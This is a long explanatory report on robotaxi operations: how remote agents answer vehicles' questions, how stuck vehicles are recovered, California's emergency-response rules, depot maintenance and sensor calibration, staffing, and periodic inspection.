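Changing the question is the easiest option. An open question, such as "What is happening here?", would encourage the agent to look at the whole scene, but it takes longer to answer, and software might misread the reply. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that guidance must be in a form the vehicle can interpret unambiguously. Even the one-word "No" in Austin was ambiguous. A short menu would be clearer: a school bus with signals on, a school bus with signals off, not a school bus, or cannot tell. The last choice is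 important because an agent limited to "Yes" or "No" may guess.

A second agent would help most if the two made different mistakes. In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of people were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid had not pointed out, and to follow its wrong instructions. Two agents who see the same image and the same question may well make the same mistake. The second should at least answer without knowing the first one's answer. Asking two agents about everything would keep 67 of the 70 busy on average, leaving only three for a sudden rise in demand. A company would therefore have to reserve this check for school buses, railway crossings and other high-stakes cases.

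Letting the system reject advice takes very little time, but the system needs evidence of its own to do it well. Say its cameras put the chance that a bus has active signals at 70%, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is:

(0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

That is far too high for driving past children. If the cameras had put the chance at 95%, a "No" would reduce it only to 50%. In the first case, a second "No" from an agent whose mistakes are independent of the first agent's would reduce the 11% to less than 1%. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a system should not treat one answer as final. Waymo has not said how its system weighs an agent's answer, though in Austin one "No" was enough. A system can also reject answers simply because they arrive late, as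 May Mobility's does by blocking expired commands.

An agent can also keep watching after answering. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an agent who confirms the vehicle's path, monitors the drive and intervenes if something goes wrong. Waymo's agents instead return to the pool after answering. An agent who had watched the Austin car move off might have noticed the stop arms and withdrawn the answer. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, although later experiments with harder images found a smaller benefit.

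When a self-driving car is in doubt about a school bus, the safest response is to stay put. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that any reason to move can wait until the bus has closed its door and turned off its signals. The wait is usually less than a minute, and the car doesn't need to ask anyone for help. Waiting works because the bus eventually leaves. At a dark traffic light, the doubt can last for hours, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. A car also can't wait forever behind a broken-down bus with its lights on. A sensible rule would be to wait a few minutes and then ask two agents.

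The same choice exists for a whole fleet. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school bus hours, and the company refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. The district's request seems reasonable. Suspending service for a few hours on school days would have inconvenienced many passengers, but Waymo already had evidence that its cars were making mistakes around school buses, and the people at risk were children.

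### When help still makes driving safer

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had crossed quickly between stopped cars near a school. The child had minor injuries. An agent in Novi could not have prevented the crash but helped afterwards. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

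Waymo also relies partly on human help to address faults in its software. Its remedy for the construction-zone recall included more remote assistance for cars that enter a closed part of a freeway, according to the company's report to NHTSA. Koopman, often critical of the company, told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation" and that machine learning is at its worst in such situations (*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026).

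Whether help makes driving safer depends on how many errors agents prevent and how many they add. For example, if the system would do the wrong thing without help in 20 of every 1,000 situations it asks about, and agents correct 90% of those errors, they prevent 18. If they also give harmful advice in 1% of the 980 situations the system would have handled correctly, they add about 10. Help is then clearly worthwhile, provided the errors are equally serious.

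If better software reduces the system's own error rate to 0.5%, the same agents prevent only 4 or 5 errors per 1,000 requests and still add about 10, so their help causes more errors than it prevents. A company therefore has to keep reducing its agents' errors as its software improves, or stop asking them some kinds of question.

To check which side of this line it is on, a company would need four facts about each request in a sample: what the car would have done without an answer, what the agent said, what the car then did, and what a careful reviewer later decided was right. Waymo should be able to collect much of this already. When its system resolves a request before the agent replies, the company could sometimes let the agent finish and compare the agent's answer with the system's.

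Hidden test requests would also help. Airport X-ray machines insert fake weapons into images of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. A company could similarly send its agents recorded scenes of school buses with flashing lights. This would measure the agents' error rate and make "Yes" a less unusual answer.

Crash statistics would miss most of these errors, including the Austin mistake, which caused no crash. Investigators could reconstruct that mistake because the bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. Koopman notes that the school bus reports come mainly from Austin because of these cameras, while reports in Atlanta have depended on witnesses. There is usually no such camera when an agent wrongly tells a car that a street is open. NHTSA could supply a small part of the missing data by publishing how many of the later school bus incidents followed an agent's answer.

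## Who moves a driverless vehicle that is stuck?

After fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A remote agent can suggest a way around a parked van but can't recharge a battery, so someone had to go to these cars in person.

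### From a second attempt to a tow truck

Recovery normally starts with the automated driving system trying again by itself, perhaps by reversing a little or planning another route. This requires working sensors and some free road, but no connection. If that fails, a remote agent looks at the scene and suggests a way out. The agent needs a connection, and the car must still be able to drive itself.

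The next option is to move the car remotely at low speed. Most American developers rule this out, though Tesla allows it and Waymo has built a tool for doing it at 2 mph in emergencies. Moving a car remotely requires working brakes and steering, and a better connection than sending it advice does. It suits a car that only has to move a few metres to clear the lane.

If the car still can't leave, the company sends a field crew to drive it away by hand. The crew needs a way to get in, such as a code or a door that remote staff can unlock, and the car needs a steering wheel and pedals. The crew also has to get through traffic that the stuck car has made worse.

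A tow truck is used when other methods fail, or straight away after a serious crash. Most robotaxis are electric and generally have to be carried on a flatbed, because turning their driven wheels on the road can damage the motor. If the battery is flat, the parking lock may stay on, and the tow driver then has to put skates under the wheels. The tow driver also needs to know that the car won't drive off. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to explain how to switch off the automated mode, how to check that it is off, and how to coordinate a tow with remote staff.

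Removing the steering wheel makes the field crew's job much harder. Nobody can climb into a Zoox robotaxi and drive it away, so moving it takes a remote command, some kind of plug-in controller or a tow truck. During the San Francisco blackout, people manually retrieved at least 63 Waymo cars. Without steering wheels, those cars would have depended on tow trucks or remote staff who were already overloaded.

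Smith argues that such stops should count against the driving system. He has pushed for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition, and says a system is arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. California gives driverless testing permits only to Level 4 and Level 5 systems, so a Level 3 system would not qualify. The current rules are more lenient, requiring a company to describe how its car will move out of the travel lanes after a failure, but only "to the extent practicable".

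### What California requires in an emergency

California's legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The law's emergency-response requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. A company must keep a free phone line open for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads, and staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device so that an officer beside it can reach a person within 30 seconds.

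Whoever answers the telephone line must have "situational awareness", so a call centre that only takes messages would not be enough. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires that person to know about all the autonomous vehicles on the road, while the DMV's rules mention only "the autonomous vehicle". The statute's wider duty would be more useful to a dispatcher calling about five cars at one junction.

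Under AB 1777, remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" allows a company to offer only one of these, including immobilisation, which does not help when the car is already stuck. The law also sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company could answer in ten seconds, take 40 minutes to clear the street, and still meet every time limit it sets.

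Some cars have an override system that lets a person at the scene immobilise or move them. For these cars only, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system and train them to use it.

When officials send an emergency geofencing message, the company has two minutes to direct its cars away from the area. An agency has to register first, and the company then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a city that waits until an earthquake to register will be too late.

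California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside the area "must exit". The rule itself only requires the company to "issue direction" to its fleet, so a company can comply fully even if one of its cars remains stuck in front of a fire station. The department explained in its statement of reasons that it had matched the wording to the statute after companies and others complained that the draft went further.

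Every company must also publish a *First Responder Interaction Plan*, a manual for police, fire and ambulance crews. It covers how to tell whether passengers are inside, how to cut the power, which parts of the car's body are safe to cut through, how to put out a fire and how to get the car off the road. The company must review the plan at least once a year. Firefighters in a city with several robotaxi companies will have to learn several of these manuals.

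Under AB 1777, the DMV may not renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency duties. Deployment permits do not need renewal, so for a company already in service, this condition matters mainly when the company wants to expand its permit.

The state will also fine robotaxi companies when their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That is a generous allowance, since the usual American standard is for the first fire engine to reach a fire within four minutes of setting off. The fine would have applied to the 40-minute delay that Waymo cars caused an ambulance during the blackout, but not to a ten-minute delay on the way to a cardiac arrest.

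Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Companies there now need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state law behind the rules, SB 2807, requires the plan to explain how to reach the company's support staff and how to remove and tow the vehicle. The law sets no time limit for answering calls comparable to California's 30 seconds.

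### Counting immobilisations

Before the 2026 rules, the DMV learned of stuck driverless vehicles only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly briefing paper. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority told the state utilities commission that robotaxis were blocking lanes for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. The authority thought most stops went unreported because they happened late at night, when few people were around.

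Companies must now report immobilisations monthly for vehicles they are testing without a driver and quarterly for vehicles in service. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* lists the fields for these reports.

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Date and time | When the immobilisation occurred |
| Vehicle | The 17-character identification number |
| Location | Latitude and longitude, precise to about ten metres |
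| Speed limit | The limit on that road, in metres per second |
| Length | Minutes until a person at the scene or a remote driver drove the car |
| Earlier efforts | Whether the driving system, remote assistance or something else tried to move it |
| Removal | Test driver, remote driver, remote assistant's command, first responder, company crew, tow truck or other |
| Circumstances | Blocking an emergency vehicle or station, on rail tracks, interfering with an active emergency, several of the company's cars stuck within 50 metres of each other, or other |
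| Narrative | A short description if the circumstances are "other" |

For privately owned cars, the manufacturer can leave out the date, time, location and identification number.

The removal field should be the most useful in the argument over costs, because it shows whether the company's own crew or police and firefighters moved the vehicle. But the form has no field for what caused the stop, whether passengers were on board, or when the crew arrived. The length of the stop is also unclear when a car is towed, because nobody drives it away.

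A bigger limitation is that the reports leave out cars that eventually move again without a human retrieving or driving them. Only about 4% of Waymo's long stops during the blackout are known to have ended with a retrieval. Most of the others would probably not appear in the reports, even if the car had blocked a junction for half an hour before an agent answered.

The DMV does not appear to have published any results yet. The first full quarter under the new rules ran from July to September 2026, so there may not be much to publish. Companies can also ask the department to keep parts of their reports confidential. In January, a judge reprimanded Waymo for withholding the number of times its vehicles stopped during a blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

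### Who pays for the rescue?

At San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said that responders had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". She said they had moved many of the cars themselves, and that this work could delay their response to life-threatening emergencies.

The available count suggests a smaller number, with police or firefighters moving two of the 63 cars. That is a minimum, so Carroll may still be right about the total. Besides moving the car, someone has to check for passengers, direct traffic around it and call the company.

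The problem extends beyond San Francisco. In July 2026 NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded that the companies solve it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Smith also mentions Austin and argues that responders in such cities are "effectively subsidizing" the companies.

At the hearing, Waymo accepted responsibility for its poor communication. Its staff explained that they had not paused the service immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations. They had also relied on the electricity company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic. Waymo has since retrained its hotline staff and changed its software.

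Waymo also told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. If so, the cars may save ambulance crews more work over a year than they create. This is a reasonable argument about the average effect, but fewer crashes over a year don't help a fire engine get through when robotaxis are blocking its route.

The company would have needed many crews of its own to handle the blackout. If each of the 63 retrievals took 45 minutes, including travel, they would have taken about 47 hours of work, enough to keep eight crews busy for six hours. The 45-minute figure is an assumption and is probably too low for a city in gridlock. Keeping eight crews ready every evening for such a rare event would be expensive, so companies have a reason to rely on whoever is already on the street.

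One idea at the hearing was for Waymo to pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, the food delivery service, to help stalled cars. A courier could easily shut a door a passenger left open, but driving a robotaxi out of a busy junction would require training, insurance and a secure way to give a stranger control of the car.

Cities could instead bill the company for each rescue, as many American cities bill the owners of burglar alarms that repeatedly go off by mistake. AB 1777 contains no such fee. A fee seems fair even though police often help human drivers with broken-down cars for free, because those drivers are there to put the car in neutral and help push it, whereas a robotaxi company has chosen to put nobody in the car. The fee would need to be high enough to change what the company does, unlike Waymo's parking fines.

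San Francisco would probably need California's help to introduce one, because the state regulates robotaxis. The city would also need a reliable record of who moved each car, which the new immobilisation reports could provide.

### Trucks on motorways

Waymo's cars have stayed off American freeways since November 2026, so for now getting stranded there is mainly a problem for driverless trucks. California exempts heavy trucks from AB 1777's requirements for a two-way voice device and override access, but not from its requirement for a telephone line. An officer beside a stopped truck may therefore have to phone the company.

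Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the driver places them about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that beacons would be as safe. In October 2025, the agency granted Aurora a temporary waiver.

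At 65 mph, a driver covers 200 feet in about two seconds, so on a straight road the furthest triangle adds little warning. A bright beacon may be visible from much further away. Near the crest of a hill, the rules allow a triangle up to 500 feet back, where drivers can see it before they see the truck. A beacon fixed to the cab can't provide that warning, but nobody has to make a dangerous walk along the shoulder to place it.

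Road closures cause trouble even for a truck with no faults, because the detour may include a low or weak bridge. Under the California DMV rules, remote staff may not rely only on an ordinary mapping app to choose a truck's alternative route. If the truck exceeds a height, length or weight limit on the official detour, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone assesses whether it can get through.

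Aurora's trucks accept no remote driving commands, so if remote advice doesn't get a stuck truck moving, someone has to get into the cab. On a 240-mile route with a crew at each end, a truck that breaks down halfway is 120 miles from either crew, or about two hours at 60 mph. A loaded truck can weigh up to 80,000 pounds and needs a heavy recovery vehicle. If its air pressure has dropped, its brakes lock, and the tow crew must restore the pressure or release the brakes by hand. A local towing firm would usually arrive before the company's own crew, but it can start work safely only if the company has already taught it how to shut the truck down.

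## Who maintains the vehicles, and what does the work involve?

Robotaxis return to a depot regularly for charging and cleaning. Waymo's largest depot in San Francisco can service hundreds of cars a day, according to Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026). The people who service cars there work for Transdev, a transport contractor, and other outside companies.

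### A day in the depot

A Waymo car that is low on charge drives itself to a free charger and shows a low-battery symbol on its roof dome so that a worker can find it and plug it in. Other symbols mean that a car is already charging or needs troubleshooting. Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off* reported that this self-parking saves the company from paying people to drive cars around the lot. The article followed an earlier visit to the same depot, which then had 19 charging stations for two cars each.

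A *handler* makes sure that each car is in the right place, collects the data it has recorded and deals with technical problems. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a San Francisco handler who worked for Transdev. Jalopnik's summary of the interview, *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, says that dirty cars go to a cleaner and that weekend nights are the worst for vomit. One passenger left two pigs' heads in the back, which a taxi driver would have noticed before picking up anyone else.

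The sensors need cleaning too. A smear on a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can weaken the returning light. Self-driving cars often have sprays or small wipers that clean the sensors on the road, but these don't remove all the dirt. Wiping a camera cover with a gritty cloth can permanently scratch it.

A depot job advert on EV Careers lists what a worker checks before a car goes out: tyres, lights, fluids, charging equipment and visible damage. The worker reports anything worrying to a senior technician. Waymo's mechanics replace brakes and fluids, as well as lidars and other sensors. Electric cars slow down mostly by running their motors as generators, so their brake pads wear slowly, but the discs can rust from lack of use.

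Somebody also has to review the fault logs. A sensor might cut out for half a second on a rough road and then work perfectly in the depot, so the log may be the only sign of a loose connector. One fault like this may not justify taking the car out of service, but the same fault in 50 cars suggests a bad part. A Waymo job advert describes a role passing this kind of information between engineers and depots and turning it into standard procedures.

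Workers do all this under time pressure, because a car earns no money while it is in the depot. Business Insider saw a whiteboard listing "productive times" for servicing vehicles. Tracking time is reasonable, but a worker can easily save a minute by checking a tyre less carefully.

Public accounts don't make clear whether one named person releases each car back into service. American aviation rules require the person who approves an aircraft's return to service after maintenance to sign the record and add a certificate number. In a depot where handlers do the checks and technicians do the repairs, each could assume that the other has cleared the car. A signature would make one of them responsible for confirming that the repair is finished and the calibration is still valid. Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles partly addresses this problem by requiring the vehicle's keeper to carry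 out an extended check before operation each day and a full one every 90 days.

Much of the work is routine in any taxi garage, but it often leads to extra jobs that are needed only because the car drives itself.

| Ordinary work | Extra work on a self-driving vehicle |
|---|---|
| Washing the car | Cleaning every sensor cover without scratching it |
| Plugging in the charger | Downloading recorded data and running software start-up procedures |
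| Reading the car's fault codes | Reviewing the automated driving system's own log |
| Replacing a bumper | Calibrating any radar behind it |
| Aligning the wheels | Checking that the sensors still match the direction of travel |
| Repairing the heating or air conditioning | Keeping the driving computers cool |

### How calibration works

Each sensor measures positions relative to itself. To work out where a cyclist is on the road, the driving system needs the sensor's position on the car and the direction it points. *Calibration* measures both and corrects any error. Waymo's Jaguars have 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, so the system also needs measurements of how the sensors line up with one another. If a camera and a lidar give positions a metre apart for the same object, the system may detect one pedestrian as two or attach the lidar's distance to the wrong object.

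Small angles matter because the error grows with distance:

sideways error = distance × tangent of the angular error

An error of one degree makes an object 100 metres away appear about 1.75 metres from its true position, which is nearly half the width of an American motorway lane (about 3.7 metres). A lorry parked on the shoulder could appear partly in the car's path, or a stopped car could appear mostly out of it.

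| Angular error | At 30 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 5 cm | 17 cm | 35 cm |
| 0.5° | 26 cm | 87 cm | 1.75 m |
| 1° | 52 cm | 1.75 m | 3.5 m |

On a slow city street, most of what a vehicle needs to detect is within 30 or 40 metres. A loaded truck at 65 mph needs well over 100 metres to stop, so its sensors must be much more accurate. Moving one end of a 10 cm wide bracket by only 1.75 mm turns the sensor mounted on it by one degree.

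A vertical error can be worse. Some driver-assistance cameras estimate the distance to a car from how far below the horizon its tyres meet the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, tyres 50 metres away are about 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the camera has tilted by one degree, the system will measure 0.7 or 2.7 degrees, depending on the direction of the tilt, and estimate the distance as about 120 or 32 metres. Lidar avoids this mistake because it measures distance directly, but a lidar with the same tilt could make a bridge 100 metres away and 5 metres above the road appear to have only 3.25 metres of clearance, too little for most large trucks.

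Workshops calibrate sensors in two main ways. For a *static calibration*, a technician parks the car on a level floor and places targets, such as printed patterns for cameras and metal reflectors for radars, at measured positions around it. Software compares where each target appears with where it should appear, and stores a correction. If the technician sets up the targets crooked, the software will align the sensor in the wrong direction.

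For a *dynamic calibration*, someone drives the car at set speeds on well-marked roads while the software works out the correction from lane lines and other features. Heavy rain or worn lane markings can prevent the calibration from finishing. Some car models need both static and dynamic calibration.

A self-driving car can also check its sensors on the road by comparing their readings with one another and with mapped landmarks, such as kerbs and poles. It can then correct small drifts without a visit to the workshop. The comparison with the map is important because two sensors on the same bracket may shift together and still agree with each other.

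Carmakers require calibration whenever a sensor is replaced or refitted, according to *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Repairs to nearby parts can also make calibration necessary, because replacing a windscreen disturbs the camera behind it and replacing a bumper can move a radar. Thick paint or filler on the bumper can weaken the radar's signal.

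Suspension repairs can change the car's height and tilt. If the axles are 3 metres apart, raising the back by 5 cm tilts every sensor on the body by about one degree. Larger wheels or a new radiator can also disrupt driver-assistance systems, according to S&P Global. Technicians may have to move a sensor to reach the radiator, so repairing a leak can mean calibrating the sensor afterwards.

### Faults after repairs

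The best-known evidence on repair quality comes from the IIHS survey, which covers driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. The institute contacted more than 3,000 owners of cars with front crash prevention, blind spot detection or driver-assistance cameras. Most had never needed these features repaired. Of the nearly 500 who had, about half reported problems with them afterwards.

About two-thirds of owners reported problems after a repair that involved a new windscreen, and nearly three-quarters did after a repair for crash damage. Under half did after other repairs. Some owners had to have the same feature repaired more than once.

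About two-thirds of the owners said their repair had included calibration, and this group reported more problems than the rest. Harder repairs are more likely to need calibration, so this doesn't show that calibration causes faults. The IIHS does take the difference as a sign that workshops are struggling. Some calibrations need a large space, expensive equipment and special training. The software also changes often, and carmakers have no common procedure.

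Alexandra Mueller, who designed the survey, cautioned that owners' accounts can't show how widespread the problem is (Autobody News, *IIHS Research Scientist*). Nobody measured where the repaired sensors pointed. An owner would notice a warning light that stayed on but probably not a camera that pointed half a degree to the left, so the survey could miss some of the most dangerous faults while counting many harmless ones.

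The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the IIHS, analyzed insurance claims for Subaru and Honda cars and found that crash avoidance systems reduced claims by about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones. The sensors therefore seem to hold up well in normal use, and the greater danger comes when someone takes the car apart for repairs.

These findings apply only partly to robotaxis. A depot technician works on one or two models, using the developer's tools and instructions, and may do the same calibration several times a week. The independent workshops in the survey service dozens of models. Robotaxis also have overlapping sensors, so one may reveal an error in another. But they have many more sensors that could be miscalibrated, drive far more miles a year, and have no driver to brake when the system misplaces an object. No operator appears to have published how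 often its cars leave the depot with a calibration fault. The survey is probably a better guide to what would happen if private owners took self-driving cars to ordinary garages.

### Technicians, contractors and training

Depots employ far more people than control rooms. Avomo, a contractor, has more than 200 staff for about 400 automated vehicles in Austin and Atlanta, according to AV Fleet Tech's *Uber just quantified what an AV depot actually costs*. If everyone works 40 hours a week, about 48 of the 200 are on duty at any time, or one for every eight vehicles. Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each remote agent on duty in February 2026. By this rough comparison, work on the ground takes about five times as many people per vehicle as remote help. Avomo's total may include managers and field crews, and the number of qualified technicians is certainly smaller.

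Depots are fairly small. Lyft runs one for Waymo in Nashville, where workers inspect, charge and clean the cars and check tyre pressures. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an 80,000-square-foot facility there, Waymo's largest yet, will have about 70 full-time workers. Jalopnik puts the number at about 70 for every Waymo depot, which seems high if the largest has no more than that. The head of Moove AV, the contractor that runs Waymo's Phoenix fleet, says in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) that a mid-sized city needs four to six depots.

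The San Francisco handler earned $29 an hour, and a Transdev job advert in the same city, *Site Autonomous Vehicle Care*, offered $26 to $30. At $29, a full-time worker earns about $60,000 a year, or $83 per car per day if there is one worker for every two cars. Waymo's half a million weekly trips average about 16 per car per day if spread over 4,488 cars, so depot wages would be about $5 per trip. Pay is probably lower in Austin and Atlanta, but this estimate excludes benefits, payroll taxes and rent.

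Companies therefore want to automate the depot as well. Rocsys, which makes charging robots, says its system could improve labour efficiency by up to 75% at a depot with 50 bays and save up to $1.7 million a year, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*. At $60,000 a worker, the maximum saving equals about 28 jobs. The estimate is the vendor's own and probably assumes that the bays are busy most of the time. Rocsys says automatic charging would free people for cleaning and inspection, but it plans to automate those jobs later. A depot that automates them will need another way to find faults, such as loose trim or a cracked sensor cover, that a worker plugging in the vehicle might have noticed.

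Training ranges from a few days to formal courses. The handler attended separate orientations at Transdev, Waymo and Google, then trained for one week. Handlers in the Bay Area move between depots and learn only two hours before a shift where they will work, which must make it harder to get to know a site and its equipment.

Technicians need more training. Aurora has launched a programme with On the Road Garage, a workforce training group in Dallas, that teaches advanced diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair. It offers practical work and routes to industry credentials, and is open to newcomers and experienced workers who want to retrain. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* that Waymo pays for technician scholarships and helped Bronx Community College create an automotive technology programme.

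Most American states do not license car mechanics, so certification is largely voluntary. The National Institute for Automotive Service Excellence, which certifies mechanics, has a test for driver-assistance specialists called L4, a name unrelated to Level 4 automation. A certificate like this is useful evidence that a technician understands calibration in general, but the technician still has to learn the particular vehicle.

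Using contractors adds another complication, because the company responsible to the regulator may not employ the technicians who do the work. Waymo's job advert asks for experience in auditing contractors' procedures and safety certifications. An audit of paperwork would show that a technician took the course, but not whether they did the work well. Waymo could check that by measuring the sensors on a random sample of cars just after contractors release them.

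### Does automation redistribute the work?

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said the company has not eliminated jobs in the cities it has served for a few years. The most relevant research comes from the George Washington University group whose work on taxi automation Salvador reported.

In a small study, *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) took 11 robotaxi rides and interviewed 13 people who together knew the operations of six companies. They compared their findings with two detailed earlier studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and listed who performs each task in each kind of service. Cleaning and refuelling had moved from drivers to service technicians, who also started the software and downloaded data. Each company had at least one mechanic who specialised in automated vehicles.

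Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, extended the approach with government data on occupations. They call splitting tasks "distributing", merging tasks "consolidating" and creating support jobs "scaffolding". A calibration technician's job is an example of scaffolding.

This study supports the claim that automation redistributes work but, as Salvador points out, it does not estimate how many people the industry will employ. The estimate of 57% to 76% fewer frontline jobs comes from the earlier cost model in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024). In that model, robotaxis cost less to run than traditional taxis, but labour remains a significant cost. Costs depend most on how busy the cars are and how far they drive each year, and they rise sharply if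 each worker can look after only a few vehicles.

Current staffing figures fit the estimate reasonably well. Avomo has about half a worker per vehicle. Waymo's 70 remote desks need roughly 300 people, which across 3,000 vehicles adds a tenth of a worker, for a total of about 0.6 per vehicle. The number of jobs therefore falls by 70% if one robotaxi does the work of two full-time drivers, or by 60% if it replaces only one and a half. The calculation leaves out customer support, so the true loss may be a little smaller.

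Mawakana's statement could still be true of the cities where robotaxis operate so far, because demand for rides may have grown enough to keep drivers busy. It would be harder to defend if robotaxis took most of the market. Some drivers do move into depot work, and former ride-hailing drivers are due to fill half the jobs at a second Nashville depot. Two former drivers already working for Lyft told Business Insider that they preferred the new work, though Landymore notes that Lyft had arranged the interviews.

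Industry job estimates also need careful reading. Burleigh cites a 2024 study by Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which predicted more than 114,000 jobs from deploying 9 million automated vehicles over 15 years. That is about 190 workers for every 1,000 vehicles deployed *each year*, including the people who build them. If all 9 million vehicles were still running at the end, there would be one job for every 79 vehicles, far fewer jobs per vehicle than robotaxi depots have now. The prediction may be based on most vehicles belonging to private owners, who would do some of the work themselves or neglect it.

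### Privately owned vehicles

Eno's *Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits* notes that self-driving cars that can go anywhere are not yet on sale to private owners. If they go on sale, the law will have to specify who is responsible for maintaining their sensors.

Germany's Road Traffic Act already requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to arrange regular maintenance of the systems it needs to drive itself, with no exception for households. In Britain, a 2018 law lets insurers limit what they pay an owner who failed to install a software update that the owner knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The law has no similar provision for a missed calibration. American states generally expect owners to keep their cars roadworthy, but those rules were written when this meant tyres, brakes and lights.

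An owner can see a bald tyre but not a radar that points one degree to the left. A fair rule would make the owner responsible for booking the service, reporting damage and acting on warnings. The workshop would be responsible for calibrating the sensors properly, and the manufacturer for giving the workshop adequate instructions and building a car that detects as many of its own faults as possible. At the periodic inspection, the official tester could ask for the calibration record.

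This depends on owners finding a workshop that can do the job. In the IIHS survey, significantly more owners reported problems after a repair at an independent garage than at a dealer. David Zuby of the IIHS attributed the difference to independent garages' poor access to repair information, according to Autobody News' *Inaugural Episode of Webinar Series Looks at IIHS Study*. The difference might also reflect the kinds of repair each does, since dealers handle recalls and independent garages repair more crash damage.

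The IIHS wants carmakers to put their repair and calibration instructions in one affordable database that is open to all technicians. European law already requires manufacturers to give independent garages access to repair information for a reasonable fee. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law that extends access to data the car transmits wirelessly. Carmakers have fought the law, arguing that it would make cars easier to hack. This is a serious concern for commands that could change how a car drives, but much less so for a document that explains where to place a calibration target.

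Cost is another obstacle. A simple windscreen replacement can cost as little as $250, but the Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with front crash prevention were much more likely to have glass claims of $1,000 or more. The IIHS attributes much of the difference to calibration. Owners who pay the bill themselves may be tempted to skip the calibration.

A self-driving system could stay disabled until the owner has had the work done. The case for this is strongest after a repair known to disturb a sensor, or when the car itself detects a fault. A driver who ignores a warning in an ordinary car can still watch the road, but the owner of a Level 4 car may be asleep. The car should check before it sets off, because a lockout mid-journey could leave it stranded on a motorway.

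A missed service date is weaker evidence of danger. The sensors may still be well aligned the day after the deadline, and an immediate lockout would make a car without a steering wheel useless to an owner who couldn't get an appointment for three weeks. A few weeks of warnings, followed by a ban on faster roads and then a full lockout, would be more proportionate. The fixed date still has some value because a car can't detect every misalignment.

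A lockout would also give manufacturers a way to force owners to use their dealers. To prevent this, any qualified garage should be able to clear the lockout by uploading a successful calibration result, using a tool that independent garages can buy at a reasonable price. Otherwise an owner in a small town might have to take the car to the nearest dealer on a trailer because of a cracked windscreen.

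## Can a periodic inspection test a self-driving system?

European countries require cars to pass a roadworthiness test at fixed intervals. An inspector looks at the tyres, lights, steering, suspension and bodywork, and measures the brakes' performance. The test usually takes less than an hour.

For the brakes, the inspector puts each axle on powered rollers that turn the wheels, and then presses the pedal. The machine measures the braking force at each wheel:

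braking efficiency = total braking force ÷ vehicle weight

The EU requires the brakes of a car first registered since 2012 to produce a force of at least 58% of the car's weight. A 1,500 kg car weighs about 14,700 newtons, so its brakes must produce at least 8,500. Tyres need at least 1.6 mm of tread, and headlamps must work. The inspector can see or measure each part in minutes, and the thresholds don't depend on traffic or weather.

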